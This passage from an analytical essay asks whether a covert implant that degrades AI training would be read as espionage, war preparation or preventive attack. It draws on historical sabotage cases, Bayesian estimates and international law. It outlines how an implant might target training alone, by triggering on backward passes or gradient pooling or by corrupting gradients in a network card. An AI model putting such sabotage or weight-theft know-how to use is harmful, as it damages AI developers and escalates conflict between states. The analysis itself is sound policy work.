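fast16 also had separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software. Its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because puzzled engineers had gone back to the old version and the saboteurs had found out. If so, someone was watching this one group of engineers over a long period. Nobody could update an altered chip in the same way.

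### The inference about Iran

Nobody has admitted making fast16. Zetter thinks the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it, given the leaked list and the knowledge of nuclear physics the malware required. The list shows only that the NSA knew about fast16 and told its operators not to worry about it. SentinelLABS does not name a country. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls it "probably US in origin", and the Russian trade outlet CNews attributed it to the NSA in a headline. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment when Fountain asked, and the Israeli military did not respond.

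That Iran was the target is also an inference. According to Albright, engineers in Iran were using both programs at the time, and the focus on uranium fits Iran. Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found many recent Iranian studies that probably break the 2015 nuclear deal's ban on computer models of nuclear explosions, though these are little evidence about 2005. Albright told Zetter that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, which appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, describes the victim as the group doing implosion calculations for a weapons programme and calls Iran a credible target.

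The dates do not quite fit this theory. In 2007 American intelligence concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German intelligence believed that the work had resumed in 2005, and Albright thinks a much smaller programme continued using only computer simulations. Whoever ordered fast16 may also have been wrong about what Iran was doing.

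The purpose of fast16 is therefore much clearer than who wrote it or who its victim was. Its rule selects only uranium implosions, which shows what the saboteur cared about. But outside specialists worked out what the rule meant only 21 years after it was written, and Guerrero-Saade had to obtain an old simulation program that is no longer sold. Their reading can't be compared with the victim's, because it is not clear that the victim ever found the code.

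### A military operation, according to Antiy

The Chinese security firm Antiy published a long response around April 26, three days after the SentinelOne analysis and before anyone had shown that fast16 acted only on implosions. It called fast16 "a full-fledged military operation" rather than intelligence gathering, because the software altered results and stole nothing. In support, it cited a 2018 NSA framework that sorts the effects of cyber operations into monitoring, exfiltration, modification, denial and destruction, and it counted the last three as attacks. Antiy contrasted Stuxnet, a "hard-kill" that broke machines, with the "soft-kill" of fast16, whose damage might appear only years later, when investigators would first blame the designers or the materials.

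The classification looks sound, and Symantec's findings strengthened it. Antiy's account of the aim now looks less accurate. Antiy treated all three candidate programs as confirmed targets, including the one that Chinese engineers use to design buildings and bridges, and concluded that the attacker wanted to weaken a country's nuclear engineering, infrastructure and water management. It also said that the errors were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, whereas Symantec found a routine that cut values by 90 percent. Within a month, the apparent target had narrowed from a whole society to one step in designing a bomb. Symantec could not identify a possible third target program, so a small part of Antiy's wider reading remains open.

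A government that found an implant in an AI cluster might make the same mistake in its first few days. Its technicians would know that the implant corrupted a certain kind of arithmetic, but might not yet know whether that arithmetic was used only in AI training or also in weather forecasting and weapons design.

Antiy also called the disclosure psychological warfare, and said its dramatic descriptions of undetectable sabotage were meant to persuade Iran that it could not defend itself. It treated American authorship as a fact, and noted that SentinelOne has government contracts and chose to present its findings when negotiations were close to collapse and the United States and Israel might go back to war with Iran. The Vibes' *tehran denounces nuclear weapon narrative* (2026) dates the start of large-scale American and Israeli attacks on Iran to February 28, about eight weeks before the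 presentation.

The timing is weak evidence that the disclosure was meant to intimidate. Guerrero-Saade had found the sample in 2019, and Zetter reports that he and a colleague spent years failing to understand it before they turned to AI for help. Antiy praised the technical work. But a disclosure can intimidate people even if nobody planned it to. Zetter, who does not share Antiy's suspicion, still thought the revelations would remind Iranian engineers that nothing in their programme was safe from digital sabotage.

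### Stuxnet

Iran found Stuxnet while the programme it attacked was still running. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges, which are fast-spinning tubes, separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Stuxnet spread widely between Windows computers but released its payload only when it found Siemens industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz. One version closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. A later version looked for frequency converters made by one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer, which set the speed of a motor. If the converters were running at centrifuge speeds, it changed those speeds while showing the operators normal readings.

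Zetter reports that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet at Natanz in the fall of 2007. A Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010, after it had spread beyond the plant and made computers crash. By then it may have wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, according to an estimate by Albright's institute. In a 2016 chapter on nuclear facilities, Van Dine called it "an extremely precise weapon" with a very limited purpose, which put no lives in danger. That description fits the payload, but Stuxnet also infected about 100,000 computers, many in companies that had nothing to do with uranium.

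The Iranian government first described Stuxnet mainly as a spying tool. In September 2010 Reza Taghipour, the telecommunications minister, called it a "spy worm" and said that the damage to government systems was not serious. Mahmoud Liaii, an official at the industry ministry, announced that an "electronic war" had begun against Iran, but he thought the worm was designed to send production-line data abroad. This was a reasonable mistake, because Stuxnet did send information to outside servers, and in July Western analysts had suspected industrial espionage.

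Around the same time, the German engineer Ralph Langner showed that Stuxnet altered the controllers, and in November Symantec linked it to frequency converters. On November 29, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that Iran's enemies had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". In April 2011, Gholamreza Jalali, the head of Iran's civil defense organization, blamed the United States and Israel and demanded an explanation from Siemens.

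Iranian officials took about ten weeks to go from publicly describing Stuxnet as espionage to calling it sabotage, and they did so mostly after foreigners had analysed the code. They may have known more in private, since the engineers at Natanz could see the broken centrifuges. When they acknowledged the sabotage, they also said it had achieved little. Zetter said on the hacking podcast *Darknet Diaries* that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, and few specialists disagree. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered attacks with it, but neither government has officially taken responsibility.

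Iran's direct response was mostly practical. It replaced the centrifuges, announced the arrest of alleged nuclear spies and put more effort into cyber defense. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage was thin and that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing. But Zetter writes that the engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage whenever they saw a glitch. That suspicion would waste a lot of effort in an AI training cluster, where chips regularly fail for innocent reasons.

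### American banks and Saudi Aramco

Whether Iran also retaliated is disputed. On August 15, 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. From September, floods of traffic repeatedly knocked the websites of large American banks offline. American officials blamed Iran for both, and in 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, saying they worked for companies that served the Iranian government, including the Revolutionary Guards. Iran denied involvement.

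The groups that claimed responsibility did not give Stuxnet as their reason. One said it had attacked Aramco because of Saudi policy in countries such as Syria and Bahrain, and the other said it was protesting against an anti-Islamic video. These could have been cover stories. According to a 2013 NSA document, published by The Intercept two years later, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activity against Iran's nuclear sector. That could include Stuxnet, but sanctions had also just cut Iran off from much of the world's banking system, which would be a good explanation for the choice of banks. The same document linked the Aramco attack instead to a destructive attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, from which it said Iran had learned.

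If this was revenge for Stuxnet, it came two years after Stuxnet was discovered, through groups that Iran could disown, and against websites and office computers. The NSA document is the best evidence for the connection, but it records only how one of Iran's adversaries interpreted messages that no outsider has seen. The attacks weakly support the idea that a government will answer sabotage of a strategic programme by attacking the saboteur's equivalent programme.

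### Faulty chips for the Soviet Union

The oldest precedent involves hardware. In 1981 France gave the United States documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell, including a list of Western technology the KGB wanted. Gus Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that he proposed to the CIA's director that the United States supply the listed items itself, in versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later.

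According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The KGB's list determined the targets, since it contained only items Moscow wanted badly enough to steal. The sabotage was less narrow than fast16 or Stuxnet, which each targeted a single process.

This operation is the closest known parallel to a sabotaged AI chip, but the evidence for it consists largely of a few sentences by Weiss, who helped run it. Nobody has published an altered chip or a Soviet report of finding one. The evidence for the more famous part of the story is even weaker. In *At the Abyss* (2004), Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had worked with Weiss, wrote that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article mentions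 turbines, but no explosion. A retired KGB officer from the region told the Moscow Times that the only blast he knew of that year was caused by poor construction, killed nobody and took about a day to repair. He had reasons to protect his service's reputation, but no independent evidence of the larger explosion has appeared.

The Soviet government seems to have made no public accusation at the time. To complain about faulty chips, it would have had to admit stealing them. Weiss expected the operation to benefit the United States even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything the KGB had collected. A Chinese company that buys smuggled AI chips is in a somewhat similar position to the Soviet government, since it cannot easily return them or complain to the manufacturer.

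### Pumps, power supplies and explosives in Iran

Iran bought much of its early enrichment equipment through the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who also supplied Libya and North Korea. The CIA recruited members of the Tinner family, Swiss engineers who worked for Khan. In August 2008 the New York Times reported that inspectors had found vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya that looked fine but did not work properly. The inspectors traced the pumps from a German manufacturer to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. A European official said experts there had made sure the pumps would fail. The saboteurs did not need a clever trigger, because hardly anyone outside a secret enrichment programme would order such equipment from Khan's suppliers.

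In 2006 a power supply that came through Turkey failed at Natanz, and about 50 centrifuges exploded. The following year Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, told an Iranian interviewer that someone had "manipulated" the equipment. Although he was describing sabotage, he reported a quality-control response, saying that his staff now checked all imported instruments before using them. Iran released no evidence, so the power supply may simply have been bad, and sabotage may have been the less embarrassing explanation.

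Iranian officials used stronger language when they claimed to have found explosives. In September 2012 Alaeddin Boroujerdi, who chaired the parliamentary committee on national security, said that experts had found explosives inside Siemens equipment that were set to go off once it was in use. Siemens replied that it had done no nuclear business with Iran since the 1979 revolution. Both statements could be true if someone had intercepted Siemens equipment on its way through middlemen. In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then a vice president, said that Iran had found explosives inside a centrifuge platform its nuclear agency had bought. He gave this as an example of the dangers of buying through middlemen to get round sanctions. Neither claim has been independently confirmed.

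Iran reacted most sharply to an explosion at Natanz on April 11, 2021, which cut the power and damaged many centrifuges. Reports differed over whether hackers or a planted bomb had caused it. Iran called it "nuclear terrorism", blamed Israel and promised revenge. Two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, far closer to weapons grade than before. The sabotage might have slowed the programme, but it also gave the government a reason to push it further. Iran probably also wanted more bargaining power in negotiations.

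### The pager attack

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded within minutes of each other. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese officials counted at least 37 dead, including two children, and around 3,000 injured. According to news reports, Israel had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. Israel's prime minister acknowledged that November that he had approved the operation.

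As in the Khan network, the saboteurs chose their victims by controlling what one customer bought. But this attack targeted people, and it came almost a year into a conflict in which the two sides were already exchanging fire daily. Hezbollah learned of the implant when the payload went off, so it did not have to work out what the implant was for. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said that the explosions could amount to a declaration of war. Israel escalated its bombing within days and killed him on September 27, so Hezbollah's response is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to sabotage alone.

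If Hezbollah had found the explosives in its pagers a week before they detonated, it would probably still have understood their purpose, because explosives have no use in spying. The purpose of a radio in a solar inverter or an extra circuit in an AI chip would be much harder to determine.

### Why officials spoke of attack and did little

A government's use of the word "attack", or even "war", is poor evidence of what it thinks an operation was for. Liaii spoke of electronic war while describing the theft of industrial data. Iranian officials already regarded the United States and Israel as enemies who wanted to stop the nuclear programme, so any hostile code fitted what they believed. Analysis of the payload, together with broken machines that they could no longer blame on bad manufacturing, changed their account of Stuxnet. They then had to say what it was for, and they mostly described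 an enemy trying to hold back their nuclear progress. That is close to a preventive attack as defined in this comparison, although they did not use the term or carefully distinguish prevention from war.

Embarrassment and secrecy helped keep the responses limited. A government that protests loudly also tells its public that foreigners got into its most secret plant, which helps explain why Ahmadinejad stressed how few centrifuges were affected. The victims also often had something to hide. Iran has always denied having a nuclear weapons programme, so it could hardly complain that someone had falsified its bomb calculations. Most victims of a tampered AI chip would be freer to protest, because AI training is legal and companies publicly announce their largest clusters.

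The damage was also repairable, and apparently only the pager attack killed anyone. By the time Iran had identified Stuxnet, the most useful response was to install new centrifuges. To retaliate, Iran would have had to confront much stronger opponents over an operation they would not admit to. That prospect may have restrained Iran more than it would restrain the United States or China.

These cases are a biased sample. The public knows about sabotage that someone found, leaked or boasted about, but not about victims that quietly fixed the problem. Almost all the public statements also come from one country, which was under sanctions and had few good options for striking back. The Soviet Union is the only superpower among the victims, and there is no public record of what its leaders thought of the chips, or of whether they ever found them.

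## Would an implant aimed only at AI training be read as preventive attack or as espionage?

An implant that could only spoil AI training might be read as preventive because it would be a poor tool for coercion or espionage. Coercion means putting pressure on a government by hurting it or threatening to. A state that shuts down a water plant in a war leaves people without water, and their government may come under pressure to make peace. If the same state spoils the training of an AI model, no one loses a service, because the company's older models keep running and the new one just comes out late or worse than expected. The implant wouldn't copy any secrets either. The remaining motive seems to be slowing the rival down before it becomes dangerous.

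Reading the implant as a preventive attack assumes that investigators know it affects only AI training, that the cluster does no work important in a war, and that fear is the only reason to slow a rival. When they first found the device, investigators would probably know little beyond its location.

### What there is to steal

By the rule of thumb from the water utilities, an implant aimed only at AI training would be read as espionage, because both the cluster's design and the model weights in it are worth stealing.

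The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, suggests what a thief might want. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines. At the time, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer with a Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

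In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage counts. He let the trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

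By October the Justice Department was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned five Chinese companies it linked to Ding. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus, a sanctioned start-up investor, denies investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

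The case is good evidence that people steal the secrets of AI clusters, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was behind this theft. Prosecutors had Ding himself, his files, his pitches to investors and his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he hoped to give China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". But he applied in late 2023, after the copying covered by the charges. In the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria considered what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and found the evidence insufficient.

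Investigators of an implant would have the same problem with dates and probably no defendant, but they would not have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof. Intelligence officials can call something espionage because that is the most likely explanation, and many would call Ding's conduct espionage on that basis.

Ding also didn't need an implant, because he worked at Google. If insiders can take this much, a state that goes to the trouble of altering hardware might want something they can't easily provide. That could be sabotage or a copy of every new model for years, and nobody has accused Ding of helping with either. An implant's location may not show which purpose it served. A device in a network card, for example, could be well placed both to copy data passing between machines and to corrupt the gradients that the chips pool at each training step.

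### What a cluster does in a war

The claim that nobody would miss a training cluster in wartime is roughly right for a building that only trains models, but many buildings also do other work. The chips that train a model can also run it for customers, and operators can move them between the two jobs as demand changes. A cloud company may rent part of the same site to a bank and another part to an army.

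On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had hit it deliberately to find out what such centers do for the enemy's military and intelligence services, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike.

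Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, who wrote the analysis for RUSI, a British defense think tank, think Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, interfere with military computing, and make ordinary people feel the war by disrupting their payments. They consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings it hit. Outsiders still don't know whether they did, and an Amazon spokesperson did not answer directly when DefenseScoop asked whether the three sites handled American government or military work.

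These were ordinary cloud sites, and Iran attacked them openly with drones, so the strikes are weak evidence about hidden circuits. They do show that a state at war may attack computing facilities without knowing exactly what runs there. An earlier cyberattack had a more clearly military target. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data center affiliated with the Russian military, according to Asia Times' *What Iran’s Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026).

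Jarnecki and Sylvia also point out that American technology companies drive growth in the American stock market, so attacks on them put pressure on the president. A state could therefore coerce a government through its AI companies without cutting off anyone's water. But an implant that makes a model slightly worse without anyone noticing is nearly useless as a threat, so coercion is an unlikely motive for it, even if the cluster matters a great deal in a war. An implant that could stop the whole cluster on command would be a much better threat.

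Wartime disruption can also target armed forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be more or less escalatory depending on how integral the AI is to the rival's military. An army that retrains its drones every week on new battlefield footage would be affected by the loss of its cluster within days. A company halfway through training a general-purpose model would lose months of work, but this would affect the fighting only in a long war.

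The purpose of an implant also depends on what the intruder believed about the cluster. If Chinese planners thought an American cluster trained models for the Pentagon, they might have meant to disable it in a war, even if it only ever trained a chatbot. The owner knows what the cluster was used for but can only guess what the planners believed.

### Other reasons to slow a rival

If investigators established that someone wanted to slow the company down, the motive could be fear of a rival's future power, but it could also be money. A company that releases its model six months late may lose customers to foreign competitors, and a government with a large stake in those competitors might want that to happen. A government could also want an advantage in talks about chip exports or limits on AI, since it would bargain better if the other side's next model was disappointing.

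The definition of a preventive attack used here, read literally, would cover all of this sabotage, because each saboteur wants to stop a rival from gaining a capability. But the term is useful mainly when the attacker fears what the rival would do with the capability, as Israel said it did with Iraq's reactor at Osirak. A government that learned its AI industry had lost market share to sabotage would be angry, but would have less reason to think the attacker saw the country as a future military threat.

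The motive in the best-documented sabotage of an AI training project seems to have been a personal grievance. In October 2024, ByteDance announced that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied online rumors that the damage had involved thousands of chips, and later sued him. Chinese press reports suggested that he was unhappy about how his team shared its computing resources. An intern can't easily get a chip factory to add a circuit, so the case is more relevant to tampered software than to hardware. Still, it suggests that people may sabotage training runs for reasons unrelated to the balance of power.

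There are also reasons to read such an implant as a preventive attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that states trying to stop a rival from gaining an AI-based monopoly on power would start with espionage and might then quietly degrade the rival's AI training, which they compare to Stuxnet. They report no case of a state doing this. But an official who had read such proposals would already have prevention in mind as an explanation if a sabotaged training run were found.

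Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are more skeptical. They judge that a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) is unlikely, though more likely if a state is trying to keep a monopoly on the technology than if it is trying to prevent one. Hidden sabotage is cheaper than war and easier to deny, so it may be more likely than war.

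If the second finding carries over to sabotage, how an implant is read should depend partly on who finds it. A leading state has less to gain from stealing a rival's weights and more to gain from slowing the rival down, while a trailing state would learn a lot from theft. An implant in a Chinese cluster that seemed to come from the United States would then suggest prevention more strongly than a Chinese implant in an American cluster would. This is only a tendency, because a leading state still wants to know how close its rival is, and a trailing one may want both to steal and to sabotage.

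A planner might also decide that sabotage isn't worth it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether states could sabotage training repeatedly and whether leaders would order it. Large training runs might be fairly easy to sabotage, but if an existing model needed only a little more training to gain a dangerous capability, a rival would have little warning and little to attack. An implant that delayed one run by a month would then achieve very little.

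### What "only AI training" would require

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. They do this when training a model, when running a finished one, and in many scientific simulations. A circuit that corrupted every such multiplication would damage all three kinds of work, so it would not be an attack on AI training alone.

To affect only training, the trigger would have to detect something that only training does. When a finished model answers a question, the calculation runs through the model in one direction. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to find the gradients, which they pool and use to change the weights. A trigger might detect the backward calculation or the pooling, but pooling alone would not be specific enough, because some scientific simulations also add up results from many chips.

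Replaying a training job on a healthy chip, as ByteDance does, could show investigators that the implant affects training. To show that it affects nothing else, they would also have to run other kinds of work, varied enough to set off any trigger they hadn't thought of. Even with fast16, whose trigger rule was easier to read because it was software, outsiders first thought the target was work on bridges and water systems, and only later considered work on bombs.

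The claim that an implant targets only AI training would probably be easier to prove for a change to the chip than for firmware, especially if the circuit is small enough for specialists to trace completely. Firmware can often accept updates, so an implant that only corrupts gradients in May might copy weights in June. Changes to the chip are harder to find, however.

### Putting numbers on the inference

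Bayes' rule gives a way to see how these considerations combine. The probability of each purpose after seeing the evidence is

*P*(purpose | evidence) = *P*(purpose) × *P*(evidence | purpose) / *P*(evidence),

where *P*(evidence) is the sum of *P*(purpose) × *P*(evidence | purpose) over all the purposes. The term *P*(evidence | purpose), called the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the operation had that purpose.

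The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, an official thinks a hidden foreign device has a 0.70 chance of being for espionage, 0.20 for wartime disruption and 0.10 for prevention. A high figure for espionage is reasonable because espionage is common. The Cipher Brief cites testimony by Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, that the bureau had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese espionage. These are investigations, not proven cases, and few of them involve AI clusters.

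| | Espionage | Wartime disruption | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any evidence** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of a utility as the target | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| **After finding it in a utility** | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of a training cluster as the target | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **After finding it in a training cluster** | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of a payload that only degrades results | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
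| **Training cluster, payload only degrades results** | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Likelihood of a general access device | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **Training cluster, general access device** | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the training cluster, the three products are 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 and 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. They add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.84, 0.04 and 0.12. The official then uses these results as the prior probabilities when weighing the evidence about the payload. The payload likelihoods assume that the device is in a training cluster.

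In this example, a spy and a preventive saboteur are equally likely to target a cluster, so finding the device there leaves espionage seven times as likely as prevention, as it was at the start. The location only makes wartime disruption less likely. The payload shifts the estimate toward prevention, because a preventive saboteur is 40 times as likely as a spy to use a device that only degrades results. An official who was 84 percent sure of espionage in the first week could reasonably be 72 percent sure of prevention a month later, with no new information about who was responsible.

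By contrast, how a general access device is read depends on where it is found. It might be a subverted management controller that lets an intruder do almost anything on the server. In an AI cluster, it would look like spying. In a utility, with the same likelihoods for the device, the probabilities are 0.16 for espionage, 0.84 for wartime disruption and 0.01 for prevention, so very similar hardware would look like preparation for war.

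### When the answer changes

Once investigators are sure that the payload only degrades results, prevention can be the most likely purpose even if its starting probability was low. Assume that wartime disruption still starts at 0.20 and that prevention and espionage share the remaining 0.80. Prevention is then the most likely purpose if it starts above about 0.02, and it is more likely than the other two combined if it starts above about 0.04. With a general access device, prevention would have to start at about 0.58 to become more likely than espionage, so an official would already have to consider it more likely than not before seeing the evidence.

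Other assumptions matter more. The next table changes one at a time for the payload that only degrades results.

| Changed assumption | Espionage | Wartime disruption | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Prevention starts at 0.02 and espionage at 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Crisis: espionage starts at 0.40, wartime disruption at 0.55, prevention at 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
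| Cluster also serves the armed forces, so its likelihood under wartime disruption is 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| One spying device in ten seems only to degrade results | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

In the crisis row, the official already expects a war. The circuit and the building are the same, but wartime disruption is now the most probable explanation by a small margin. For a cluster that serves the armed forces, prevention remains slightly more probable unless the likelihood rises above 0.48.

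The last row is perhaps the most worrying. The original figure of 0.02 assumes that a spying device almost never looks like a sabotage device. But investigators might miss the part that copies data, or a badly designed spying device might corrupt calculations by accident. If a spying device looked like sabotage one time in ten, espionage and prevention would be about equally likely. Before announcing that a device had no way of getting data out, officials would be wise to ask how thoroughly anyone had looked for one.

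The reading also depends on who is judging. Chinese officials know that American export controls are meant to hold back China's AI, so they might start with probabilities of 0.30 for prevention, 0.50 for espionage and 0.20 for wartime disruption. After finding a payload that only degrades results, they would raise prevention to 0.90. After finding a general access device, they would put espionage at 0.79 and prevention at 0.18. This suggests that even a suspicious government should normally suspect spying first if it finds only a means of access, although governments don't have to reason this way.

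The example also leaves out commerce, bargaining and grudges as motives. Suppose the official gives prevention and commercial sabotage 0.05 each, instead of giving prevention the full 0.10, and every piece of evidence is equally likely under both. The final 0.72 then splits into 0.36 for each. Evidence from the chip can't separate them, because both saboteurs would want the same circuit. Investigators would need evidence from outside the cluster, such as intercepted orders or a pattern in the saboteur's choice of companies.

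### Does the medium matter, or the target?

The cases described so far differ in whether the tampering was in software or hardware and in whether the target was a civilian service or a strategic programme.

| | Civilian service | Strategic programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Volt Typhoon in utilities: preparation for war. Salt Typhoon in phone companies: espionage. | Stuxnet: spying at first, then sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. fast16: sabotage of bomb design, according to outside analysts. |
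| **Hardware** | Radios in solar inverters and modems in port cranes: possible spying or disruption, with no settled reading. | Faulty pumps and power supplies for uranium enrichment: sabotage. Altered chips for the Soviet Union: no known Soviet reading. |

On this evidence, the target affects how officials interpret a discovery more than the medium does. The supposed purpose changes from left to right. Officials talked about war when they found intruders in a water utility, and about an enemy holding back their nuclear work when they found tampering at an enrichment plant. From top to bottom, mostly their confidence changes, because investigators who found hardware often had no record of anyone using it.

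Salt Typhoon is an exception, since phone companies are civilian services, yet officials called the intrusions espionage. How an intrusion is read seems to depend more on what the victim holds and what the intruder does there than on whether the public relies on the victim. This weakens the simple comparison between AI clusters and power grids, because an AI cluster, like a phone company, holds a great deal worth stealing.

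The table also can't show how much of the difference in how discoveries were read comes from the target and how much from the payload. The strategic cases usually involved a payload that caused damage or was meant to, while most of the civilian discoveries were of access, or of hardware that might provide it. The public record has no good example of a victim finding a quiet, general-purpose access device inside a strategic programme and explaining what it thought the device was for. Iranian officials did claim to have found explosives before they went off, but the purpose of explosives is obvious.

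An AI cluster resembles a phone company in that it usually belongs to a business that sells to the public, and a nuclear enrichment plant in that governments increasingly treat it as a strategic asset. An enrichment plant also has secrets, but few states would tamper with one just for commercial advantage. The phone company seems a better comparison for a device that only provides access, and the enrichment plant for one that spoils calculations.

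### Dormant and used devices

If an implant has already acted, what it damaged and what it left alone are better evidence of its purpose than its circuit diagram. A device that had sent model weights to a foreign server would be a spying device, whatever else it could do.

A dormant device has a capability and, at most, a condition for using it, but the fact that nobody has used it is also evidence of what it is for. A state that wants to slow a rival has reason to act soon, since every model the rival completes is a lost opportunity, while a state saving the device for a war has reason to wait.

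Suppose investigators find a circuit that only degrades results, and establish that it stayed inactive through two major training runs. As an illustration, assume the chance of this is 0.10 if the purpose was prevention, 0.80 if it was wartime disruption, and 0.50 if it was espionage and the circuit only looked like a sabotage device. The earlier result gave probabilities of 0.72 for prevention, 0.15 for wartime disruption and 0.13 for espionage. The new evidence changes these to 0.28, 0.47 and 0.25, so wartime disruption replaces prevention as the most likely purpose.

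Silent corruption leaves few traces, so a company might wrongly conclude that the circuit had never fired. Even if it hadn't, the trigger might be broken, or set for a larger model than anyone had trained yet. If technicians found the device in a crate before anyone had switched the server on, its inactivity would not be evidence of anything.

An implant that gives general access may be used for a different purpose after delivery. An operator who wanted both to steal a model's weights and to delay its training would probably copy the weights first, because corrupting a training run might expose the device. Investigators who found the implant before any sabotage began would see evidence of espionage and could miss the planned attack.

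## What would each reading lead a government to do?

Governments have familiar ways to respond when they decide they have found a spying device. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly because Russian intelligence had used software from the company SolarWinds to spy on federal agencies. If a government thinks a device was meant for use in a war, it will search for others, warn the rival, and perhaps seek similar access of its own. Governments have no comparable routine for a device meant to keep a country's AI from improving. International law narrows the choices a little, but lawyers classify an operation mostly by what it did, so a finding about its purpose affects the politics more than the legal position.

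### Espionage, intervention, force and armed attack

The most detailed guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which about twenty international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. It sets out their view of existing law and is not legally binding. Many governments have since published their own positions, which only partly agree with the manual.

The experts thought that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out might. Most thought this held however serious the theft. On that view, a state that copied a rival's best model weights would break the rival's criminal law but probably not international law.

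A state may breach another's sovereignty by causing damage on its territory without permission, and the experts thought this applied whether the damaged computers belonged to the government or to a company. Governments disagree about this rule. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no separate rule of this kind for cyber operations, while the French armed forces ministry said in 2019 that any unauthorized penetration of French systems by a state may be a breach.

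Prohibited intervention is more serious. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice described it as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits, is more serious still. The court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, which give the victim a right to defend itself by force. The United States, however, has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defense.

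The manual judges whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of ordinary military operations. The experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh, including severity, how directly the harm followed, and whether the operation had a military character. They agreed that an operation that kills people or destroys a significant amount of property is an armed attack, and that stealing information is not. They disagreed about whether serious harm without physical damage counts as an armed attack, as when an operation crashes a major stock exchange.

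### A dormant implant

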